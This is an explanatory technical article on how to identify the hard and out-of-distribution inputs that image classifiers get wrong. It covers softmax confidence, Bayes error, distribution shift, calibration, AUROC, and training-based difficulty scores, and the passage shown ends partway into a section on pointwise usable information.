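# Identifying the hard and out-of-distribution inputs on which classifiers systematically err

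## Classifiers, confidence and distribution shift

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. The list may have two labels ("tumour" and "normal" for a small square of tissue) or a thousand (the object names in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs). Every classifier used on real data makes mistakes, and the mistakes tend to cluster. Some misclassified inputs are difficult even for people. Others look unlike anything in the training data, and some are neither difficult nor unusual but still get a wrong label with high confidence. Research on these errors aims to find the inputs a classifier is likely to get wrong, work out what they have in common, and flag new ones before anyone has checked the answer.

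### From an input to a probability

A classifier of tissue images might take a 96-by-96-pixel patch from a microscope slide of a lymph node and decide whether the centre of the patch contains tumour. In a neural network, each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The numbers in the last hidden layer are the *features*. The final layer computes one raw score per label, the *logit*, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant: $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the list of features, $w_k$ holds the weights for label $k$, and $b_k$ is the constant.

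Logits can be negative or large, and they add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the list has three labels, "tumour", "normal" and "no usable tissue", and a patch gets the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts "tumour". Its highest probability, 0.84, is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), which is commonly used as its confidence and also provides a simple way to detect mistakes.

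Two properties of the formula matter when reading that 0.84 as a degree of certainty. It depends only on differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing. The exponential also grows fast, so raising the top logit from 4 to 5 lifts the confidence from 0.84 to 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave this fast growth as the reason softmax outputs are so often confident. They fed random noise to a network trained to classify handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. The probabilities must sum to one over the listed labels for any input, and those labels don't include "none of these" unless someone adds it.

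### Error rates, and errors that nobody can avoid

Developers usually split their labelled data three ways. They fit the network's weights on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions of the network, and keep the test data aside to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new inputs. They usually measure performance by the error rate, the probability that the predicted label differs from the true one.

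The tissue patches above come from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. The tissue dataset has 455,954 patches from five hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives results for a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, trained on 302,436 patches from three of them. Its accuracy was 96.6% on 33,560 validation patches from the same three hospitals. The other two hospitals contributed no training data, and its accuracy was 78.7% on 34,904 patches from one and 67.3% on 85,054 patches from the other.

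The last figure amounts to about 27,800 wrong answers on 85,054 patches. Because it is an average, a pathologist who knows only that a third of the answers are wrong can't tell which ones, and has to recheck them all.

Better training could remove some of those errors, though perhaps not all. The *Bayes error* is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which still makes mistakes when the input does not fully determine the label. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the formula for two labels. If $\eta(x)$ is the true probability of the first label given input $x$, the best classifier picks the more likely label and is wrong with probability $\min(\eta(x), 1-\eta(x))$. The Bayes error is the average of that probability over all inputs. For a blurred patch that is tumour with probability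 0.7, the probability of error is 0.3, while for a clear patch it is close to 0.

When a photograph shows several objects, the picture alone may not determine its label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet validation images and found that 33.3% of them have more than one valid label. One shows a desk with a mouse, a keyboard and a mobile phone, but its only official label is "computer mouse". According to Volkov and colleagues, the official label usually came from the search query that had retrieved the picture. If 60% of such desk photographs are labelled "mouse" and 40% "keyboard", a perfect observer who always answers "mouse" will be wrong 40% of the time. Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of labels have a different problem, which is that they are incorrect even though the picture does determine the right answer.

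The Bayes error also depends on how much of the scene the input preserves. Ushio and colleagues discuss CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for which around 50 people labelled each image after it had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The Bayes error estimated from their disagreements is higher than the measured error of a good network, which would be impossible for the true Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues attribute this to the official labels, which effectively come from the larger original images, where there was less to disagree about.

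### When the data change

An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The source can change in two main ways. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct label is still one of those the classifier can choose. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines this as a change in the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ between training and test, while the probability of each label given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. The move to another hospital is mostly a covariate shift, since the label "tumour" keeps its meaning but the laboratory stains its slides differently. *WILDS* cites earlier work that points to staining as the main source of variation between hospitals.

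Under *new-class shift*, which many papers call semantic shift, the input's true class is not one the classifier can choose, so any class it assigns is wrong. For example, a pathology slide might show a disease that the developers never included. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* that a model with a fixed set of diagnoses must still assign one of them.

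Papers define OOD differently. *COOkeD* (2025) reserves the term for inputs from new classes and counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID, arguing that a classifier should handle them. That definition suits a detector of unknown classes but is poorly suited to finding errors, because every patch from the fifth hospital belongs to a known class and the DenseNet still misclassified a third of them. A wider definition of OOD that covers both kinds of shift is more useful for finding errors.

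OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. *Near-OOD* inputs resemble it closely and are hard to detect, while *far-OOD* inputs hardly resemble it. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around a classifier that identifies dividing cells in stained tissue. The benchmark treats images of the same kind of tissue from other scanners as covariate-shifted, and images of other cancer types, some from dogs, as near-OOD. Its far-OOD images show cervical and breast cells from other medical applications, with other stains.

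These boundaries are disputable. A dividing cell in a dog's tumour is still a dividing cell, so that case could equally be called covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues report an objection from other researchers that going from X-rays to CT scans leaves the labels unchanged, yet nobody would expect an X-ray classifier to work on CT scans. They respond by classing a dataset as near-OOD when its context differs enough that one would reasonably expect classification to be unreliable. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it defines the category partly by expected error, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the category to predict error. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also applies "near" and "far" to covariate shift, and it seems best to treat the two words as describing a degree of shift.

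The size of a drop in accuracy also needs careful interpretation. In the original *WILDS* experiments on the hospital data, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%, but the second figure had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across retrained copies of the same network. Patches from the new hospital may also simply be harder to classify than patches from the familiar ones. *WILDS* gives the example of wheat heads, which are harder to count where farmers plant more densely, even for a model trained on those fields. The cleaner test is to train a second model partly on data from the new source and evaluate both models on the same inputs. That requires labels from the new source, which are often unavailable.

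Newer networks have narrowed the gap between hospitals but not closed it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tissue images. The models consistently beat older networks but still lost accuracy when the test images were unlike the training images. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of twenty such models in which none was fully robust to differences between medical centres. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traces mistakes about cancer type to images of other classes from the same centre; a shared stain can lead the model to confuse two different cancers.

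### Calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. To check this, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stresses that calibration can be judged only over a whole dataset, not from a single prediction.

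Many networks are overconfident after training, partly because training pushes the probability of the given label towards 1. A common fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the classifier gives the same answer with less confidence. Developers choose $T$ using data they already have, so it may not suit the next hospital. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment in which several methods of estimating uncertainty became less well calibrated as the test images became more corrupted.

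A perfectly calibrated classifier can still make confident mistakes. One in ten of its answers at confidence 0.9 should be wrong, and it is more troubling when these errors are concentrated in one kind of input. Suppose a classifier assigns confidence 0.9 to each of 100 patches. It gets all 80 patches from well-stained slides right, but only 10 of the 20 from a badly stained slide. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, but its accuracy on the badly stained slide is only 50%.

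Calibration is thus a weaker property than knowing the true probability for each input, as Ushio and colleagues also note. In the extreme case, the tissue classifier could attach the confidence 0.966 to every patch from its training hospitals. It would be perfectly calibrated there and of no help in finding a single error. (Multicalibration, a stricter requirement, asks for the match to hold within every group from a specified collection.)

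### Thresholds and AUROC

A classifier's confidence can be a poor estimate of the probability that it is right and still be useful for ranking its answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that average confidence on *wrong* answers was 80% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 86% for a handwritten-digit classifier. Right answers tended to score even higher, by enough to help distinguish them from wrong ones.

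To use it, one sets a threshold and flags every input whose score falls below it. Here are six patches in order of confidence:

| Patch | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | right |
| B | 0.95 | right |
| C | 0.90 | wrong |
| D | 0.84 | right |
| E | 0.70 | right |
| F | 0.60 | wrong |

A threshold of 0.80 flags E and F. It catches the error at F but misses the one at C, and E is a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.92 catches both errors but also raises false alarms on D and E. Lowering it to 0.65 removes the false alarms but still misses C. No threshold avoids both kinds of mistake, because C is wrong but scores higher than D and E, which are right.

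The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of right answers flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The classifier gets four of the six patches right and two wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. F scores below all four right answers and C below two of them, so six of the eight pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking would give 1 and a random one 0.5.

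AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores would ruin any calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.75. The constant confidence of 0.966 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half.

The same arithmetic applies to OOD detection, with ID and OOD in place of right and wrong. Kahya and colleagues follow a common convention and set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which means the detector wrongly flags one ID input in twenty.

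The AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution against relying on it alone when the numbers of errors and correct answers differ greatly. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers. At the training hospitals, where the tissue classifier makes about 34 errors per 1,000 patches, the threshold would flag about 127 patches per 1,000, of which 31 would be errors. At the hospital where the classifier makes 327 errors per 1,000, it would flag about 361, of which 294 would be errors.

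## Deciding which inputs to look for: difficult, unfamiliar or misclassified

People often look for a classifier's mistakes by collecting difficult inputs or inputs unlike the training data. This often works, since classifiers make more mistakes on both. But an input can be difficult, unfamiliar or misclassified without being either of the other two, so this search misses some errors and collects many inputs that the classifier gets right.

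### Eight combinations

Take "difficult" to mean, for now, that people find the input hard to label. Each input is then easy or difficult, ID or OOD, and the classifier's answer is right or wrong. All eight combinations can occur:

| For people | Source | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | ID | Right | An airplane seen from the usual angle; answer "airplane" |
| Easy | ID | Wrong | A truck whose cabin is missing from the picture; answer "ship" |
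| Difficult | ID | Right | An unclear photograph that closely resembles a training image with the same label |
| Difficult | ID | Wrong | A handwritten 4 that looks like a 9; answer "9" |
| Easy | OOD | Right | An ostrich, enlarged by a zoom; answer "ostrich" |
| Easy | OOD | Wrong | A frog, shown to a classifier of cats and dogs |
| Difficult | OOD | Right | A blurred tumour patch from a new hospital; answer "tumour" |
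| Difficult | OOD | Wrong | The same patch, shown to a weaker classifier; answer "normal" |

The truck comes from *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025). Meng and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 89.93% accuracy, then looked for images that were easy by every measure they had but that the network misclassified. People found the truck easy to classify, but the network's prediction settled on "ship" in its early layers. Another image showed a ship with a green deck on green water, and Meng and colleagues suggest that the network associated green with frogs. They present these explanations as guesses that need further testing.

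The ostrich example comes from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023). After the zoom, an ImageNet classifier still labelled the picture "ostrich" with 98% confidence. The zoom affected three OOD detectors much more. Each had originally scored the picture as more familiar than 99% of a set of images from new classes, but after the zoom that figure fell to 84% for one detector and about 61% for the other two. This is only one picture, but it shows how a detector can respond to a change that doesn't make the classifier err.

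The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also unclear. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at brightness factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4. Rejecting all the factor-2 images as OOD would discard about four correct predictions for every error. Guérin and colleagues mention a less ambiguous definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. However, that definition depends on the classifier and applies only to sets of images, not to single ones.

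Difficult inputs need not be unusual. *OODBench* (2026) places hard examples, such as blurred images, partly hidden objects and dogs that look like wolves, inside the training distribution but in its thinly populated regions. *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026) describes a small test of whether hard examples are outliers, using a medical dataset about cholesterol. It counts an example as hard if the model was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The hard examples did not stand out as outliers at a cut-off of either three or four standard deviations from the mean. This is weak evidence, because a record can pass such a check if its values are each ordinary but rarely occur together.

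### Difficult for whom

The table's measure of difficulty was based on people, and other measures give different results. Meng and colleagues measured each image's difficulty in three ways.

To measure difficulty in the data, they found the training images most similar to each image, pixel by pixel, and computed the share with a different label from that image. This requires no trained network, but the result depends on the choice to compare pixels.

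They measured difficulty to the model by *prediction depth*. At each hidden layer, they found the training images whose representations were most similar to the input's and took a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the number of layers after which the vote always agrees with the network's final answer, so a low depth means that the agreement began in an early layer. The vote is compared with the network's own answer, not the true label, so a wrong answer can have a low depth, as it did for the truck.

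They measured how difficult each image was for people by how far 51 human labels disagreed with the official one. An image with an incorrect official label would therefore score as very difficult even if all 51 people agreed on what it showed.

These measures can diverge in either direction. Some images of airplanes were easy for people and well represented in the training data, but the network reached a stable answer only in its late layers and got it wrong. Judging by the neighbours, Meng and colleagues think the network mistook a vapour trail for a bird's neck or leg. Other images were hard for people, but the network classified them correctly because the training data contained near-copies of them.

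Difficulty can also be relative to a family of models, such as fifty copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. If one copy misclassifies an image and the other forty-nine get it right, the error is probably due more to chance in training than to the image. An image that all fifty get wrong is difficult for that family, though larger networks might classify it easily. A difficulty score is hard to interpret unless researchers specify which people or models it applies to.

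### A taxonomy of hard training examples

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, sort hard examples by why they are hard. They divide a training set into easy examples, with distribution $P^e$, and hard examples, with distribution $P^h$. Each type of hardness involves different conditions on the input $x$ and the label $y$. The *support* in the table is the set of inputs that the original data source can produce.

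| Type | Change to the example | Condition on $P(x)$ | Condition on $P(y \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | $(x,y) \to (x,y^*)$ | $P^e(x) = P^h(x)$ | $P^e(y \mid x) \neq P^h(y \mid x)$ |
| OOD or outlier | $(x,y) \to (x^*,y)$ | $P^e(x) \neq P^h(x)$; hard examples lie outside the support | $P^e(y \mid x) = P^h(y \mid x)$ |
| Atypical | None needed; rare but valid | $P^e(x) \neq P^h(x)$; hard examples lie inside the support, where data are sparse | None stated |

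Mislabelling has three subtypes. Every wrong label may be equally likely, or the wrong label may depend on the true class or on the individual picture. For instance, a person is more likely to mislabel a car as a truck than as a dog. OOD examples may be near (a noisy or pixelated version of a familiar image) or far (a photograph of a pet in a collection of handwritten digits).

Seedat and colleagues advise considering OOD examples for removal because they are probably anomalies or errors. Atypical examples are valid, so developers should usually keep them and may need to collect more.

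The condition that $P(y \mid x)$ stays unchanged suits covariate shift, such as an unfamiliar stain on a tumour patch, but it fits new classes poorly. Seedat and colleagues create far-OOD examples by replacing some handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. Under the rule $(x,y) \to (x^*,y)$, a photograph of a dog that replaces a 7 keeps the label "7". No digit is a correct label for the photograph, so it could equally be classed as mislabelled. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) avoids this problem by requiring an unchanged $P(y \mid x)$ only for covariate shift and treating new classes separately.

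The equality is also hard to interpret if hard examples lie outside the support of the original data, because no input then occurs in both groups and there is no $x$ at which to compare the two conditional probabilities. The most sensible reading is that a competent person would apply the same labelling rule to both groups. The rule gives "tumour" for a new stain and a label that is not on the list for the dog.

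The line between atypical and OOD inputs is just as hard to draw in practice. Nobody can tell from a finite dataset whether an unseen viewpoint has probability zero or one in a million. Researchers also classify much the same change differently. Seedat and colleagues magnify images twofold to create atypical examples, while Yang and colleagues describe their zoomed ostrich as a covariate shift, a form of OOD.

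The taxonomy also has no category for ambiguous inputs, such as a 4 that looks like a 9. Such digits may be common, correctly labeled and from the usual source. They are difficult because the image does not determine the label, and this ambiguity produces Bayes error.

These types describe training examples that are hard to learn from, which are not necessarily the inputs a trained classifier gets wrong. A network may learn a rare example perfectly well, and it may classify a mislabelled image correctly but have its answer counted as an error. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that a difficulty score alone does not show which type of hardness is present, and in their tests the quality of the scores varied with the type.

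### Outlier labels and failure labels

Similar confusion affects the evaluation of methods meant to catch errors in use. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that the stated purpose of most research on OOD detection for classifiers is to detect failures, but researchers test their detectors on whether an input came from a different dataset. Jaeger and colleagues call this the *outlier label* and contrast it with the *failure label*, which is 1 if the classifier's answer differs from the true class and 0 otherwise.

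Their example is a hypothetical classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. Its test images include apes of breeds that were missing from the training data, a meerkat and a house number. People can reasonably disagree about whether an unfamiliar breed of ape is an outlier, but whether the classifier called it an ape is a matter of fact. Four images in the spirit of that example, with the unfamiliar breed counted as an outlier, show how the two labels differ:

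| Image | Answer | Outlier label | Failure label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of ape | "ape" | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar kind of bear | "ape" | 0 | 1 |
| Ape of an unfamiliar breed | "ape" | 1 | 0 |
| Meerkat | "bear" | 1 | 1 |

A detector that gives both familiar images a score of 1 and both unfamiliar images a score of 0 has a perfect AUROC of 1 on the outlier label. Its AUROC on the failure label comes from comparing each correctly classified image with each misclassified one. The familiar ape correctly scores higher than the meerkat, but the unfamiliar ape wrongly scores lower than the misclassified bear. The other two pairs are ties, so the AUROC is (1 + 0 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.5, no better than chance. The detector accepts the misclassified bear and rejects an ape that the classifier recognised.

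Guérin and colleagues reach the same conclusion by defining a classifier's *scope* as the set of inputs it gets right, which can exclude inputs from the familiar distribution and include unfamiliar ones. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, likewise propose rejecting whatever the deployed classifier gets wrong, including in-distribution inputs, and accepting covariate-shifted inputs that it gets right. A robust classifier should then have fewer answers rejected than a fragile one on the same images.

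Failure labels depend on the classifier, so retraining changes some of them and also changes the ideal detector. Outlier labels stay the same, which makes them convenient for a benchmark that many teams will use with different networks. But Jaeger and colleagues seem right that convenience is a poor reason to prefer outlier labels when the stated purpose is to catch mistakes and the true classes of the test images are available. In their large comparison, no newer method beat MSP across a realistic range of failures, which suggests that the choice of label matters in practice.

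### When novelty matters in itself

Outlier and failure labels agree on inputs from new classes. A frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, for example, is always both an outlier and a failure. Guérin and colleagues accept this, as do Averly and Chao. The argument against outlier labels therefore rests on covariate shift and on errors on in-distribution inputs.

A new class also calls for a different response from an ordinary mistake. If a classifier calls a tumour normal, a pathologist can correct the answer with an existing label. If the slide shows a disease that has no label, someone has to add one and collect examples. A general error detector would flag both slides without distinguishing them. Yang and colleagues make a related argument that detecting new classes is useful in systems that keep learning and need to recognise new categories as they appear. Jaeger and colleagues also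 treat new classes separately, leaving misclassified ID inputs out of that evaluation so that those errors do not obscure how well a method detects new classes.

According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), detecting new classes is what most researchers in the field mean by OOD detection. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), like *COOkeD*, expects the classifier itself to cope with covariate shift. That is a reasonable goal, but until a classifier reaches it, its errors on shifted inputs still need flagging. (Whether detectors built on a classifier's features can recognise new classes at all is a separate dispute, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) takes up.)

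It can be unclear whether an input belongs to a new class. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. If it has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, a cat is arguably an unfamiliar kind of animal rather than a new class. OOD test sets also contain clearer errors. *In or Out?* (2023) reports that their images often contain objects from the training classes, so a detector that correctly recognises such an object as familiar is marked wrong.

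### Three reasons to doubt an answer

*What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) combines unfamiliarity, ambiguity and past errors in one scheme, which takes inputs that some measure of uncertainty has flagged and sorts them by the likely reason. All the calculations use the network's features and a *kernel*, a function whose value is high when two sets of features are similar.

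An input is an *outlier* if its average similarity to the training examples is lower than that of any training example. To sort the remaining inputs, Sun and colleagues group labelled validation examples by their true class $a$ and predicted class $b$. For a new input $x$, they write $P_{a,b}(x)$ for its average similarity to the examples in that group. If the classifier predicts $\hat{c}$ for $x$, they compute two scores:

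$$T_{\text{boundary}}(x) = \sum_{c \neq \hat{c}} P_{c,c}(x), \qquad T_{\text{error}}(x) = \sum_{c \neq \hat{c}} P_{c,\hat{c}}(x)$$

Suppose the classifier calls a patch normal. The boundary score is high if the patch resembles tumour patches that the classifier correctly called tumour, which suggests that it lies near the border between the classes. The error score is high if the patch resembles tumour patches that the classifier wrongly called normal, which means that it lies in a region where ID errors are frequent. An input can exceed both thresholds, and one that exceeds none is classed as "other".

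Each category suggests a different remedy. For outliers, the remedy is labelled data from their part of the input space. For boundary cases, some further training may be enough to move the boundary. Regions of frequent error away from the boundary are harder to fix and may need different features or a different training set. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where a linear classifier consistently misclassifies two small clusters. The clusters are familiar because they appear in the training data, but no small adjustment of a straight line puts them on the correct side.

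Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on handwritten digits mixed with artificial ambiguous digits, and used pictures of clothing as outliers. The scheme flagged all 1,000 clothing pictures without a false alarm, though clothing is easy to tell from digits. To test whether it could detect regions of frequent error, they used a set in which half of the classifier's answers were wrong. The scheme caught 93% of the errors, and 92% of its flags were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 37% of the flags would be correct for a classifier that errs on 5% of its inputs.

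The truck without a cabin would probably go undetected. If its features lie among those of ships, it is not an outlier, and there are no correctly classified trucks nearby to raise its boundary score. Its error score rises only if the validation set contains similar trucks that the network also misclassified as ships. If the network's confidence in its prediction is high, the uncertainty measure may not flag the truck in the first place.

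### Three meanings of "systematic"

Errors like those in the misclassified clusters are often called systematic. The word has three meanings in this field, and an error can fit one without fitting the others.

An error may *recur across retrained models*. If two separately trained copies of a network each err on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. A much larger overlap means that something other than chance in training causes the shared errors. The cause might be the inputs themselves, the training data the models share or incorrect test labels.

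An error may *belong to a recognisable group* of inputs with a high error rate, called an error slice. For example, each copy of a classifier might misclassify a different half of the patches from a badly stained slide. Few of the individual errors would recur reliably, but every copy would do badly on the slide, and a pathologist could describe what is wrong with it.

Finally, *another model may be able to predict the error* from the input or from the classifier's features. The error score of Sun and colleagues is a simple predictor of this kind. The prediction may rest on a pattern that nobody can describe, and it may apply to only one trained copy of the classifier. Conversely, an error that every copy makes can be hard to predict without a label, because the copies' agreement suggests that they are right.

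Which inputs to look for depends on what someone intends to do with them:

| Purpose | Target | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | Incorrect labels, and examples that do not belong in the dataset | Rare and ambiguous examples can score as difficult and still be valid |
| Auditing a model | Groups with high error rates, and errors that recur after retraining | Some of these inputs look easy and get confident answers |
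| Abstaining in use | Inputs that the deployed classifier gets wrong, including all new-class inputs | Unfamiliar inputs that it gets right should pass |

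## Scoring the difficulty of labelled examples

Cleaning a dataset and auditing a model both start from labelled data, so the labels can help to measure how hard each example is. People can rank the examples by a difficulty score, then inspect, relabel or set aside the hardest ones. Some scores count how many classifiers get an example wrong. Most newer ones track a single neural network as it trains, which usually takes less compute.

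### Counting errors across learning algorithms

Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier, in *An Empirical Study of Instance Hardness*, define the *instance hardness* of an example $x$ as the share of $N$ learning algorithms that misclassify it:

$$\text{IH}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{algorithm } i \text{ misclassifies } x]$$

They used nine algorithms with default settings, including a decision tree, naive Bayes, a support vector machine, two nearest-neighbour classifiers and a small neural network. To avoid testing an algorithm on its own training data, they split each dataset into ten parts and trained on nine to predict the tenth. This meant training 5,130 models for 57 datasets, which is practical for small tables of data but not for large networks.

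All nine algorithms misclassified the same 5% of the examples, and at least half of the algorithms misclassified 17%. On seven further datasets the figures were 7% and 25%. Smith and colleagues conclude that the main cause is class overlap, where an example resembles examples of another class. One of their measures of overlap is *k-disagreeing neighbours*, the share of an example's $k$ nearest neighbours that have a different label. (Meng and colleagues used the same measure on pixels.) The algorithms misclassified 83% of the examples with high overlap, 35% of those with low overlap and 3.4% of those with none. Belonging to a rare class made little difference on its own, since the error rate for rare-class examples without overlap was 3.8%.

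The link with overlap follows partly from how overlap is defined. An example counts as having high overlap only if it looks more likely under a wrong class than under its own, which nearly means that naive Bayes misclassifies it. Most of its neighbours may also need to have a different label, which nearly means that a nearest-neighbour classifier misclassifies it. Both kinds of classifier are among the nine.

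Smith and colleagues also retrained the nine algorithms without the examples that overlapped heavily. Overall accuracy rose for all nine on test data that still included hard examples, but accuracy on the hard examples fell. This kind of cleaning is therefore a poor choice when those examples are the main concern.

### Following a network as it trains

A large network usually ends up classifying almost all its training examples correctly, so its earlier predictions are a better guide to an example's difficulty than its final ones. Training consists of many passes through the data, called epochs. Over these epochs, the probability the network assigns to an example's label can rise quickly, rise late, or go up and down.

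Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count *forgetting events*. If $a_t$ is 1 when the network classifies an example correctly at check $t$ and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\text{forgetting}(x) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[a_t > a_{t+1}]$$

Checking every example after every weight update would take too much computation. Toneva and colleagues therefore check an example only when it comes up in the small batch the network is about to train on. This adds little computation to a normal training run, but it makes their count of forgetting events a lower bound. Examples that the network never learns have no forgetting events, but Toneva and colleagues treat their count as infinite so that they rank as the hardest.

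In all five of Toneva and colleagues' training runs, the network learned and never forgot 91.7% of the handwritten digits in a standard dataset, but only 31.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Leaving out 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images, starting with the least forgotten, hardly changed test accuracy. The most forgotten images tended to have unusual features. When the researchers changed 20% of the labels at random, the examples with changed labels became the most forgotten. One weakness of counting how often each image is forgotten is that it doesn't rank the many images that share a score of zero.

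*Learning speed* measures how early the network gets an example right. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, use the share of checks during training at which the answer was correct. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, use the first time the network learns the example without forgetting it later. Speed and forgetting are related but not interchangeable. Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between the time an example was first learned and its number of forgetting events. (A rank correlation, or Spearman correlation, is 1 if two scores put examples in the same order and 0 if their orders have no consistent relation.)

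Other scores use the size of the error and not just whether the answer was right. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define EL2N, the *error norm*, as

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ is a list with 1 for the true label and 0 for every other label. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over training runs with different random starts. Paul and colleagues began with the length of the gradient, the direction in which an example pushes the weights. They showed that this length limits how much removing the example from one training step can change progress on any other example. A few epochs into training, the error norm approximates it well and is simpler to compute.

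Paul and colleagues averaged the scores over ten runs, but the runs can be short. Ten runs of 20 epochs take as many passes through the data as one run of 200. They used these early scores to remove the easier half of CIFAR-10 without losing test accuracy. An earlier version of their paper also reported success with gradient lengths computed before any training. Kirsch's *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) traced that result to a software bug. Paul and colleagues have since withdrawn the result and report that the scores do not perform well before training.

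The *area under the margin* (AUM) compares the logit of the true label with the highest logit among the others, and averages the difference over $T$ epochs:

$$\text{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\Big)$$

A negative value means that, on average, some other label scored higher than the example's own label. Kwok and colleagues compute the same quantity from probabilities instead of logits, which can change the ranking of examples because logits have no upper limit.

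*Data maps* give each example two numbers. If $p_t$ is the probability of the true label at epoch $t$, these are its mean and its variability:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad v = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\mu)^2$$

An example with a high mean and low variability is easy, one with a low mean and low variability is hard, and one with high variability is ambiguous. A related method, Data-IQ, replaces $v$ with the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is largest when the probability stays near one half. Both need only one training run, with one probability recorded per example and epoch. Learning speed needs a record of whether each answer was right, and AUM needs the true label's logit and the highest logit among the other labels.

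### Prediction depth and usable information

Meng and colleagues' version of prediction depth requires the neighbours' vote to match the network's prediction. Oh and colleagues instead use the earliest layer at which the 25 nearest neighbours give the *correct* label. The two scores can differ sharply when the network is wrong. For example, the truck without a cabin had a very low depth under the first definition, but if its neighbours never vote for "truck", it has no depth under the second and should rank among the hardest images.

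Either version needs one trained network, the training features at each layer and a search for neighbours among those features. To limit the work, Oh and colleagues examined only six points in their network, while Meng and colleagues compressed the features and searched for approximate neighbours.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta proposed *pointwise usable information* in 2022. It measures how much a model's probability for the true label improves when the model can see the input:

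$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p_{\text{null}}(y)$$

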